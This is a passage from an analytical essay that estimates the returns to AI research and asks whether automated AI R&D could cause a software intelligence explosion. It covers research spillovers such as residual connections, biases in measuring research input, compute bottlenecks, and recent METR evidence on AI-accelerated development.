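| 6× | 1.79 | 1.6 |
| 10× | 2.30 | 2.0 |
| 20× | 3.00 | 2.6 |
| 64× | 4.16 | 3.6 |

The threshold is software progress of 3.2× per year, barely above the 3× that Ho and Whitfill assumed and well inside the published interval of 1.5× to 64×. Ho's later guess of 10× for Epoch AI would put r at 2.0, while Patel and Han's 1.57× for small models would put it at 0.39. People who disagree about the pace of software progress will therefore disagree about r, even if they agree about the research process.

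Tadepalli reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed model. It separates efficiency, the research work that AI does per unit of compute, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. The model predicts runaway growth only if the returns on both exceed 1, because more copies of an AI system don't help with tasks it can't do, and a system that can do more tasks must still spread a fixed amount of compute across them. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval for efficiency: 0.45 to 2.52).

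Tadepalli then ran many simulations with values drawn from the plausible range of each input. Runaway growth occurred in 49% of them. It occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs combined. The 49% figure is only as reliable as the model and the input ranges, but the simulations show that efficiency progress is the most useful input to measure.

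The rate of progress may also not have been steady. Ho and Whitfill call the evidence for a constant rate quite weak, and suggest that reasoning models may have marked an acceleration. If efficiency growth recently sped up, an average over many years understates what the latest research input achieved. The naive formula overstates r if growth was still slowing toward a lower rate, as the Stockfish fit implies for chess.

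*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* raises a further problem caused by growth in training compute. Some gains grow with scale, so an estimate of r based on a period of rapid scaling attributes to research gains that also required more compute. In the OpenAI calculation, Forethought's rough doubling times for efficiency would give an r of 1.03 with growth in training compute (7 months) and 0.56 without it (13 months). The lower value is closer to what a software intelligence explosion would have to rely on.

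### From thousands of researchers to millions

Even a precise value of r might not predict the effects of automated research. Jones wrote the law for an economy in which the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply the research input many times within a few years, and nobody has tested the law under those conditions.

The law also sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. With λ = 1, a million times as many researchers would produce a year's worth of progress in about 30 seconds. Ho and Whitfill find this implausible, because researchers have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. With Stockfish's λ of 0.392, the same increase would speed up progress only about 225-fold, so a year's worth would take about a day and a half. Both values of λ can give the same r if β differs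 too. The early speed of an intelligence explosion therefore depends heavily on λ, which researchers can hardly estimate outside chess.

In an alternative model by the economist Phil Trammell, the current level of software limits how much a sudden increase in research can achieve. This removes the absurd result, but the model's constants are even harder to estimate from existing records.

The law also treats researchers as interchangeable. Enough weak ones can replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the person who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible, and Ho and Whitfill make a similar point about AI systems, that unlimited copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve very little. If better software makes AI systems that do research smarter as well as more numerous, the feedback could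 be stronger than r indicates. But if intelligence is what matters and not efficiency, r would be lower, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute.

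## Research that crosses between fields: residual connections and the bias from missing inputs

Both estimates of r for language models are based on incomplete counts of research effort. The estimate of 1.89 uses the number of papers on language processing, and the estimate of 0.96 uses one company's staff and compute. But language models also use ideas from image recognition, universities and rival companies. When research in one field or organization improves results in another, the effect is called a spillover. Ho and Whitfill's example is the residual connection, a part of the Transformer that owes a lot to work on images.

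### How a residual connection works

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, x, and calculates a new list, F(x), which the next layer takes as its input. With a residual connection, the network adds the layer's input back to its result:

y = F(x) + x

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn how the two should differ. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used these connections in networks that classify photographs, with each connection skipping two or three layers.

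They were trying to solve a puzzle about depth. A 34-layer network should be able to fit its training images at least as well as an 18-layer one, because the 16 extra layers could simply copy their input. When the team trained plain networks of both depths, though, the deeper one made more errors, even on the images it had trained on. With residual connections the deeper network was clearly better. The table gives the share of new ImageNet photographs for which the network's top guess was wrong:

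| Depth | Plain network | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

He and colleagues suspect that it is hard to train plain layers to copy their input. A layer with a residual connection outputs F(x) + x, so it copies its input whenever F(x) is zero, which training can approach by shrinking the layer's parameters. In their trained networks, F(x) was usually small, so most layers changed their input only slightly. Adding x requires no extra parameters and almost no compute.

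Another common explanation is that residual connections stop the gradient from shrinking. The gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter, and training calculates it from the last layer back to the first, multiplying by each layer's slope on the way. If every slope in a plain 34-layer network is 0.8, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 2,000 before it reaches the first layer. A residual connection changes each slope from F′ to 1 + F′. If F′ is 0.01, the gradient grows by a factor of only 1.4 over 34 layers. He and colleagues doubt that shrinking gradients caused the problem in their own plain networks, because those networks used a normalization method that kept the gradients at a usable size. They left the real cause for later research.

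Residual connections made almost no difference to error in 18-layer networks but lowered it by 3.5 percentage points in 34-layer networks. A team that had tested them only on shallow networks would probably have dropped the idea.

### From sequences to images, to translation and back

Something like this idea existed earlier in networks for sequences. An LSTM carries a memory from each step of a sequence to the next and uses gates to control what changes. In mid-2015, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, moved the gates from steps in a sequence to layers in a deep network. Each layer of their "highway network" computes

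y = T(x)·H(x) + (1 − T(x))·x

where H(x) is the layer's ordinary result and T(x) is a gate between 0 and 1. At T = 0 the layer copies its input, and at T = 1 it behaves like a plain layer. Borrowing another trick from LSTMs, they started training with the gates mostly closed. With a starting bias of −2, for example, and the gate's other weights near zero, T is about 0.12, so the layer passes on 88% of its input unchanged. On a test with handwritten digits, plain networks got much worse as they grew from 20 layers to 100. Highway networks didn't, and at 100 layers they did more than 100 times better than plain ones of similar size.

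*A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) likens a skip connection with a constant weight of 1 to the connection through which an LSTM keeps its memory. A residual connection is a skip connection of this kind, without gates. But calling ResNet, He and colleagues' network, a descendant of the LSTM would oversimplify its history. He and colleagues describe highway networks as concurrent work and note that these had not yet gained accuracy from extreme depth. They also list other precedents, including shortcut connections in early neural networks and a numerical method for solving differential equations in computer graphics.

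Eighteen months later the idea moved to language. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed the Transformer for machine translation and put a residual connection around every sub-layer:

output = LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x))

The original Transformer reads the source sentence with six layers of two sub-layers each and writes the translation with six layers of three. Each sub-layer has a residual connection, which makes 30 in total. *A Practical Survey on Faster and Lighter Transformers* (2021) describes these connections as inspired by ResNet. According to *Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation* (2019), stacking the sub-layers without them blocks the flow of information and probably makes training fail. If so, no amount of extra compute would make up for removing them, and they would have no finite compute-equivalent gain, like QK-norm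 at large scale.

Later Transformers normalize the input of each sub-layer, which leaves the path for x untouched from the first layer to the last. This change produced the 1.87× gain in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations.

Researchers then took the Transformer from language back to images. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut each picture into square patches and gave them to a nearly standard Transformer as if they were words. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The team took two of its three model sizes directly from BERT and could use existing language software almost unchanged.

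After pretraining on 303 million images, one of these models reached 87.76% accuracy on ImageNet, using about 680 core-days of computation. A large ResNet pretrained on the same images reached 87.54% and took 9,900, almost 15 times as much. (Dosovitskiy and colleagues warn that the optimizer and training schedule also affect such comparisons. When they pretrained on ImageNet alone, the Transformer was a few points worse than a ResNet of similar size.)

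The estimate of r = 1.44 for vision research is based on a count of people who published on vision. Some of the field's efficiency gains came from people working on translation, so the count leaves out some of the research that produced them.

### Where the techniques in language models came from

One well-chosen example doesn't show how common spillovers are. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is more systematic. It lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and gives each one's date, country, the compute used in the original experiments, and whether the work came from industry or academia.

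Seven of the 36 (19%) are marked as academic. They include the optimizer AdamW, the normalization method RMSNorm, FlashAttention, and byte-pair encoding, which splits text into tokens and came from research on translating rare words. The oldest entry is warp specialization, which divides work among the threads of a graphics processor. It appeared in a programming-languages publication in February 2014, almost 11 years before DeepSeek-V3 used it, so a count of natural-language papers would not include it.

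A company's own staff may develop only a small part of the innovations it uses. DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3. Barnett thinks even this overstates its share, because developers are more likely to cite their own work.

Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, compared the companies by checking which innovations each of the ten largest documented language models had adopted and tracing each innovation to the earliest paper that introduced it. The models used Google's innovations most, even with DeepMind counted separately, and OpenAI's about a third as often. The r of 0.96 was calculated from OpenAI's inputs alone, so it leaves out those of Google, which invented the Transformer, and of the universities.

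Neither study measures spillovers from other fields very well. Barnett's list has a single entry for the Transformer, labeled as American industry, and none for residual connections. He acknowledges that his method leaves out the earlier work each innovation builds on. Ho and colleagues credit the Transformer with more than 10% of a decade's algorithmic progress in language models, but nobody has worked out how much of that should be credited to computer vision research.

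The lists also give every innovation the same weight. Gundlach and colleagues tested four of Barnett's entries: AdamW (1.67×), rotary encoding (1.44×), SwiGLU (1.17×) and RMSNorm (1.09×). AdamW and RMSNorm are the academic ones, and they account for 53% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Adding the Transformer, which Ho and colleagues put at 9.6×, reduces the academic share to 18%. The 1.67× figure compares AdamW with plain SGD, so it includes the contribution of Adam, the older optimizer that AdamW modifies.

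### How a missing input biases the estimate

In steady growth, r is the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, divided by that of research input. Let g_M be the growth rate of the research somebody measured, and g_I that of all the research that contributed. Then

estimated r = g_A / g_M

true r = g_A / g_I

and dividing one by the other gives

estimated r / true r = g_I / g_M

The bias depends on how fast the missing research grows, not only on how much of it there is. If it grows as fast as the measured research, g_I equals g_M and the estimate is right, even if most of the research is missing. If it grows more slowly, the researcher has assumed more growth in effort than there was, so the estimate is too low. If it grows faster, the estimate is too high.

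Suppose outside research has a weight of w, meaning that total research input rises by w% when outside research rises by 1%. The measured research has the remaining weight, so

g_I = (1 − w)·g_M + w·g_S

where g_S is the growth rate of outside research. In the OpenAI calculation, g_A was 1.1 and g_M was 1.15, which gave 0.96. Take a weight of 30% and let outside research grow at 0.3, or about 1.35-fold a year. Total input then grows at 0.7 × 1.15 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.895, and r is 1.1 / 0.895 = 1.23. If outside research grows at 1.5 instead, total input grows at 1.255 and r is 0.88.

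| Growth rate of outside research | Yearly multiple | r if w = 10% | r if w = 30% | r if w = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35× | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.98 |
| 1.15 | 3.2× | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | 4.5× | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

These weights are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real value of w. Academia produced 19% of the innovations Barnett counted, and 71% of those in DeepSeek-V3 came from outside DeepSeek, but these counts don't measure w. The formula also treats w as constant, though outside research may come to matter less if it grows more slowly than company research for many years.

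### Whether the true return is higher

Ho and Whitfill think the true r may well be higher than 0.96, because the number of researchers and the supply of compute probably grow more slowly in academia than in AI companies. Companies own a rising share of the world's large computing clusters, and academia produces a falling share of notable models.

OpenAI's research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, and few organizations could have kept up. Erdil and colleagues note that when a field is new, narrow measures of input often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. With a 30% weight on outside research, r is above 1 as long as that research grows less than about 2.7-fold a year. That seems likely if we count only people. Published estimates for computer vision imply that the number of authors in the field grew about 1.9-fold a year between 2012 and 2022, a log growth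 rate of 0.64. If all outside research grew at that rate, r would be 1.10.

But research also takes experiments, and these have grown too. Among the innovations Barnett studied that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the compute used rose 2.5-fold a year, a rate of 0.93. If the number of outside projects grew at 0.64 and the compute per project at 0.93, total outside compute grew at 1.57. Combining compute and people with the weights Ho and Whitfill use for OpenAI puts growth in outside research input at 1.26 and r at 0.93, slightly below its starting value. This calculation probably overstates growth in academia, since most of the innovations come from companies, but it shows that the direction of the bias isn't certain.

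The estimate based on language papers, an r of 1.89, is probably too high. It uses the growth rate of papers, about 0.58, and leaves out research inside companies, which grew much faster. If company research grew at OpenAI's rate and had half the weight, r would fall to 1.27. Including the missing inputs would therefore tend to bring the two estimates closer together, and a value between 0.96 and 1.89 is more plausible than either end.

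The residual connection is a good example of a spillover, but it came from vision research, which was growing about as fast as language research, so leaving vision out may hardly change the paper-based estimate. The number of vision authors grew at 0.64 and the number of language papers at 0.58, and giving vision a weight of 30% changes r only from 1.89 to 1.84. This comparison is rough because authors and papers are different units, and the periods may differ.

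Ho and Whitfill also mention the counterargument that ideas from outside the major companies may be much less useful because they might not work at the scale of frontier models. Small experiments can mislead in this way. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) reports that industry teams get more citations than academic teams and produce more state-of-the-art models. But industry teams have more compute and data, so this doesn't show that academic ideas fail when tried at scale.

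Barnett's list suggests that useful ideas can come from small experiments. He estimates that about half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s, a chip widely used for AI. The experiments for AdamW took roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. But the list contains only ideas that developers adopted, so it can't show how many others failed. It also leaves out later tests at larger scale, which may have used far more compute than the original work.

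If most outside ideas fail, the weight on outside research, w, is small and the bias shrinks in both directions. This counterargument weakens Ho and Whitfill's point but doesn't reverse it. Even a small w could matter, because r is 0.96 and the threshold is 1. With outside research growing at 0.3, a weight of 6% is enough to raise r to 1.

A higher r would not necessarily make a software intelligence explosion more likely. The corrected r describes the effect of doubling all research, both inside and outside the company. If AI systems multiplied only the company's own research and outside research stayed constant, the relevant return would be (1 − w)·r. With a weight of 30% and slow outside growth, this is 0.7 × 1.23, or 0.86, which is below the uncorrected 0.96. If outside research grew at all, the uncorrected figure overstates the return to the company's own work, because some of the progress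 came from outside. The higher value applies only if automated researchers can also do the work of vision groups, universities and competitors, which may be possible for ideas that need only computers and experiments.

### Why a wider count doesn't solve the problem

Adding vision papers, or all AI papers, to the count could reduce the bias from missing inputs, but it is hard to decide which research to include. Erdil and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with chess engines. A researcher could reasonably count just the people who work on the best engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs.

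A wide count of papers includes a lot of irrelevant work. Suppose 10,000 papers a year matter for language models and their number doubles, while 90,000 papers in neighboring fields don't matter and grow by 10%. The total rises from 100,000 to 119,000, a log growth rate of 0.17. If efficiency grows at 1.1, the estimate of r based on all the papers is 6.3, instead of the 1.6 we would get from the relevant papers alone.

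Widening the count also makes double counting more likely. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* could appear under both vision and language, and adding the two fields together would count it twice. Separate calculations for each field can still include the same research, because an idea isn't used up when one field adopts it. Residual connections, for example, are an input to both vision and language, but a combined total should count them only once.

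Delays between fields can also bias the estimate of r. Residual connections took 18 months to get from the ResNet paper to the Transformer, and warp specialization took over a decade to move between fields. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* brought the Transformer back to vision after more than three years. A fixed delay doesn't bias the estimate if outside research grows at a constant rate. But if its growth has slowed from 0.6 to 0.3, and language models are only now using ideas from the earlier period, the estimate should still use 0.6. With a 30% weight on outside research, using 0.6 instead of 0.3 lowers r from 1.23 to 1.12.

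Hardware affects every field at once. When chips get cheaper, vision and language researchers can both run more experiments. A statistical study would then find that vision research rises just before or alongside progress in language, even if no ideas passed between the fields. Barnett puts the improvement in computing performance per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year, while the hardware behind each innovation grew about 2.1-fold a year. Budgets must therefore have grown too, probably in many fields together.

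The databases also contain errors. Cottier and colleagues used OpenAlex, which also supplied the counts of researchers and papers for estimates of r. Duplicates made up 14% of the works they first retrieved. OpenAlex also listed a 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper under OpenAI, because one author had since moved there, and at first it didn't link the GPT-3 paper to OpenAI.

The most serious problem for estimating growth is that OpenAlex had fewer records for 2022, and to some extent 2021, after one of its sources stopped adding entries. This gap makes research appear to grow more slowly than it did, which makes the estimate of r too high. A wider count would not fix the gap, though OpenAlex may have filled it since Cottier and colleagues wrote in 2023.

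Economists have the same difficulty with older technologies. Erdil and colleagues quote a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and others, which looked for products with good records of both research and progress. Bloom's team wanted to include the price of light, which has an excellent record of progress, but they did not know how to count all the research behind the electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs, LEDs and other things that made light cheaper. They left out light and other cases with the same problem.

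Ideally, researchers would use the data to choose the best measure of input, but Erdil and colleagues consider this far too optimistic, because often no measure fits the data better than leaving input out entirely.

### Weighting outside research by closeness

Economists who study spillovers between companies don't simply count or ignore outside research. Zvi Griliches proposed giving each company a pool of outside research, in which other companies' work counts for more if their technology is similar:

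S_i = Σ_j c_ij·R_j

R_j is the research done by company j, c_ij is how close company j is to company i on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum covers every company except i.

Adam Jaffe made closeness measurable with patents. Patent offices sort inventions into classes, so each company has a profile showing how its patents divide among them. Jaffe treated the profiles as lists of numbers and took the cosine of the angle between them:

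c_ij = (p_i · p_j) / (|p_i|·|p_j|)

The result is 1 for companies with identical profiles and 0 for companies with no class in common. The same calculation would work for fields of AI, with paper topics instead of patent classes. The profiles below are invented:

| Field | Architecture and training | Text | Images | Closeness to language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 60% | 40% | 0% | 1.00 |
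| General vision | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.59 |
| Medical imaging | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0.09 |

If 1,000 people work on general vision and 5,000 on medical imaging, a simple count adds 6,000 researchers to the input for language models. The weighted pool adds about 1,050, with 590 from vision and 460 from medical imaging, so medical imaging, which is mostly irrelevant to language models, no longer makes up most of the total.

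Jaffe found that companies got more patents from their own research when companies working on similar technology also did a lot of research. This could be a spillover, or the whole area of technology could have become more promising, as when cheaper chips help every field of AI. Companies working on similar technology are also often competitors, so one company's research may give another ideas while taking away its customers.

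Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen dealt with both problems in a study of several hundred American companies. They measured how close companies were in technology separately from how close they were in product markets. They also used changes in research tax credits, which alter companies' research spending for reasons largely unrelated to new technological opportunities. They concluded that the benefits from spillovers outweighed the losses to competitors, and that society's return on company research was at least twice the companies' own return.

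Their finding is good evidence that research in one organization helps others, but it doesn't give a value of w for AI. An economist with data on hundreds of companies can compare those with large pools of outside research to those with small ones. But AI has only a handful of leading language-model developers, and most of its fields have only a single average rate of progress.

Cosine closeness also has weaknesses for AI. It is symmetric, so it gives vision as much weight in language as language gets in vision, regardless of which field the ideas came from. It would also give almost no weight to research on programming graphics processors, which shares few topics with language modeling, even though language models depend on it. Tracing the techniques that models use would probably work better than comparing topics.

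Doing this properly would take three kinds of data that nobody has yet combined:

- A list of the techniques in successive frontier models, with the field, organization and date of each. Barnett's catalog is a start, but it would have to follow each technique back to its sources and include post-training and closed models.
- The compute-equivalent gain from each technique at the scale where developers use it, so that minor changes don't count as much as the Transformer. Barnett suggests linking the cost of an innovation to its gain in this way.
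- Yearly figures for researchers and experimental compute in each contributing field, including work that failed.

Researchers have collected effort data for narrow fields. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) assembled performance and compute data on 151 models published between 2012 and 2021 for two computer-vision tasks. To measure human input, they trained a neural network on the publication records of machine-learning authors, and it explained 60–80% of the variation in important publication outcomes. This method is much better than counting papers, but it measures only the team behind each model. The work that the team borrowed would need a separate record.

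AI also lacks an equivalent of the tax credits, something that changes outside research without changing research at the leading companies. Compute grants for universities might work if a funder allocated some of them by lottery. Researchers could then compare how often techniques from the winning and losing groups are used in frontier models. The comparison would still take years and depend on companies disclosing which techniques they use.

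## Splitting research inputs between data, algorithms and experiments

If data and algorithms both drive software progress, each should have its own return to research. Estimating those returns requires splitting both research effort and progress between data and algorithms, which nobody outside the AI companies can do yet.

Let efficiency be the product of a part due to data and a part due to algorithms, so that their growth rates add. In steady growth the return on each kind of work is

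r_data = g_data / h_data

r_alg = g_alg / h_alg

where g is the growth in efficiency from that work and h the growth in effort spent on it. The numbers below are invented, for a field in which efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 1.1 (threefold a year):

| Kind of work | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effort | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| Algorithms | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.80 |

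Someone who has only a count of algorithm researchers might divide the gain from data by 0.5. That gives a return of 1.4 on data work, more than twice the true figure. Dividing all the progress by the same count gives 2.2. The true return to doubling both efforts is 0.58 + 0.80, or 1.38, because efficiency rises by a factor of 2^0.58 and then by another 2^0.80. (This assumes that the two gains multiply. In Patel and Han's experiment they overlapped, which would make the sum too high.)

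The published estimates of r for language models may contain this error. A count of papers includes some work on datasets but leaves out the work of annotators, and Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI has no term for purchased data. If spending on data grew faster than the inputs included in these estimates, the true r is lower than estimated.

### What each kind of work uses

Data work needs researchers to design filters, engineers to build reinforcement-learning environments, and annotators and experts to write examples. Developers also buy text and recordings. They use compute to run classifiers over web pages, generate synthetic text, and train small models to test whether a new selection of data helps. Algorithm work also needs researchers and engineers, as well as compute to test architectures and optimizers at several model sizes.

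Cunningham and colleagues list what outsiders know about these inputs and what companies could publish:

| Input | Public | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Total staff at leading companies grew 2–3× a year from 2023 to 2025 | Researchers as distinct from other employees |
| Data | Minimal estimates of spending | Each developer's spending over time |
| Experimental compute | About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to something other than final training runs | What the experiments tested |
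| Compute for AI systems that help with research | OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months | The amount spent |

Even the 90% figure mixes work on data with work on algorithms. Denain and Wu, in an essay for Epoch AI, write that before a final run, companies use compute to try ideas at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. A run that tests a new data filter looks the same in the accounts as one that tests a new optimizer. A company could separate the two by recording what each experiment changed.

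### Whether researchers can replace experimental compute

Researchers can seldom tell whether a training idea works without running an experiment, so the compute for experiments is a separate research input. Its supply would be nearly fixed during a software intelligence explosion.

One common assumption is that extra researchers can partly make up for missing compute:

F = K^ε·L^(1−ε)

Research input depends on experimental compute and the amount of human or AI research labor. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of about two-thirds on compute, a thousand times as much labor on the same compute raises research input only tenfold.

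Suppose AI systems do all the research, and L grows in proportion to software efficiency, A. With K fixed, research input grows as A^(1−ε), so runaway growth requires (1 − ε)·r, rather than r, to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill therefore cut their estimates to about a third, from 0.96 to 0.32 for the baseline and from 1.89 to 0.63 for the estimate from language papers. With that reduction, runaway growth would require an r above 3.

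A less forgiving formula puts a ceiling on what labor can do alone:

F = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, each input limits the other. When ρ approaches zero this becomes the formula above with equal weights. The table shows how far research input rises when labor grows and compute stays the same, starting from K = L = 1:

| Research labor | ρ near 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
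| 10× | 3.2× | 2.8× | 2.4× |
| 1,000× | 32× | 10× | 4.9× |
| 1,000,000× | 1,000× | 24× | 5.6× |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32× | 5.7× |

With a ceiling, a high r isn't enough, because research input stops growing while new ideas keep getting harder to find.

### An estimate that flips

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, used the budgets of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to try to measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, so a company that could easily replace people with compute should have bought far more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute. It equals 1/(1 − ρ), so a σ below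 1 means there is a ceiling on the progress a company can make by adding only researchers or only compute.

The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was 2.58, which would make them easy substitutes. The second estimate was based on the assumption that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of a frontier training run. Such experiments have become more expensive, since training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. The second estimate was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.30 after allowing for errors in the data. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is within one standard error of zero, which would mean that labor can't replace near-frontier experiments at all.

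Whitfill and Wu lean toward the second result, because accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer if raw compute were the right input. But they had only one figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute, for OpenAI in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption, so the data can't show a company running more of them when prices change.

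They later tried a third version, in which better algorithms also make experiments cheaper, and got 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10. Taken at face value, with equal weights, that estimate implies a ceiling of roughly 270×, but an estimate about one standard error higher would imply no ceiling. Budgets from four companies are too little data to settle this, and Cunningham and colleagues also call the findings inconclusive.

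### Davidson's objections

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that compute will be less of a bottleneck than economists' formulas suggest. Most estimates of ρ come from industries in which the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Finally, they mostly capture effects within a year or so, but over longer periods industries reorganize around whichever input is plentiful, which fast AI researchers might do in weeks.

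Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments rather than compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A skeptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, as in Whitfill and Wu's less favorable result. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

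This is a good reply, but it is weaker if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the Transformer's advantage grew as training runs grew. In that case, measured progress could have stayed steady even while researchers were running short of useful experiments.

Davidson finds the low ceilings implausible. Estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, and he thinks unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress at least tenfold by designing better experiments, running smaller ones and stopping failures early. He bases the tenfold estimate on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. A commenter on the post added that the formula is symmetric, so if extra labor can speed up progress at most about sixfold, the same limit applies to extra compute. Compute for AI experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, which makes such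 a limit hard to believe unless today's balance of labor and compute is a special case.

His own range for ρ is −0.2 to 0, and he expects the difference between those values to matter little until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table the gap is already threefold at 1,000 times the labor, which suggests that it matters sooner. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

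### What the data share means for an intelligence explosion

The split between data and algorithms matters because automated researchers may be better at some kinds of research than others. In the invented example, if AI systems can do all the work, the combined return is 1.38, before any penalty for fixed compute. If data work needs people and their number stays the same, only the 0.80 from algorithms feeds back. This distinction matters more when a larger share of progress comes from data.

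Skeptics see data as either a limited stock or a product of human labor. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost, because little junk is left afterward. Developers still pay doctors and lawyers large sums to write training examples, which they probably wouldn't do if their models could write equally good ones.

On the other side, Ho and Whitfill note that AI systems could check and filter data, generate more varied problems and help build reinforcement-learning environments. Progress from better data, like progress from better algorithms, could then feed a software intelligence explosion. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) makes the general case for such an explosion. Davidson thinks the returns to research are comfortably high enough to produce one if compute sets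 no hard limit. The report assumed no such limit (ρ = 0), an assumption he has since called probably a bit too optimistic.

Both sides may be right about different tasks. Programs can check proofs and run code, but they can't easily check medical advice or business plans. AI systems can therefore produce unlimited practice problems involving proofs and code, and discard the bad ones. Cunningham and colleagues model an acceleration limited to "narrow" abilities, those useful for improving algorithms, while a shortage of data holds back the broader ones. Since the feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities, it could run for some time without equal gains elsewhere.

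Progress could also speed up and then stall if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose a developer uses half its compute to generate synthetic text and half to train on it. If AI cuts the compute needed for training to almost nothing but can't reduce the compute needed for generation, the total falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts.

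Gains that grow with training compute inflate estimates of r, and on fixed hardware some of them might never appear. Ability usually enters the models as C = A·T, where T is training compute. As an extreme alternative, Cunningham and colleagues consider

C = min(A, T)·T

If T is 10 and better algorithms raise A from 10 to 1,000, ability rises 100-fold under the usual formula. Under the alternative, it doesn't rise at all, because the new algorithms need more compute than anyone has.

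But researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute were fixed, they would have reason to look for improvements that work at the scale they have. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility too, and past data can't show how much such a search would find.

### How strong the feedback loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration comes from multiplying three quantities:

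r × s × 6.5 > 1

Here s is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's capability index. The 6.5 is how strongly ability responds to efficiency, and it comes from the relation between index scores and training compute. Assuming that efficiency and research inputs both triple each year makes r equal to 1, so s has to exceed 0.15.

Their estimate of the actual effect, 9%, comes from two Claude models 16 points apart. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive by the end of that period, and 4^(1/16) is 1.09. That leaves the loop short of sustaining itself, but in a METR note (2026) two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. (METR is a research organization that measures what AI systems can do.)

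The conclusion is sensitive to r. Ho's guess of tenfold yearly progress, combined with OpenAI's inputs, gave an r of 2.0, which would lower the threshold to 7.7%, so the 9% would be enough. But 9% is probably too high, because the fourfold figure comes from the engineers' own reports and covers only labor. METR (2026), in a note on Anthropic's researchers, guesses that a 3.5-fold gain in their productivity would only double the overall pace of research, since research also needs compute. A fourfold gain would then give about 5% per point. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), is more skeptical and estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself.

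Newer evidence from inside a company has the same difficulty with inputs. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. Its report, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance explains about 80% of the current acceleration. It also reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4× with other companies' models included.

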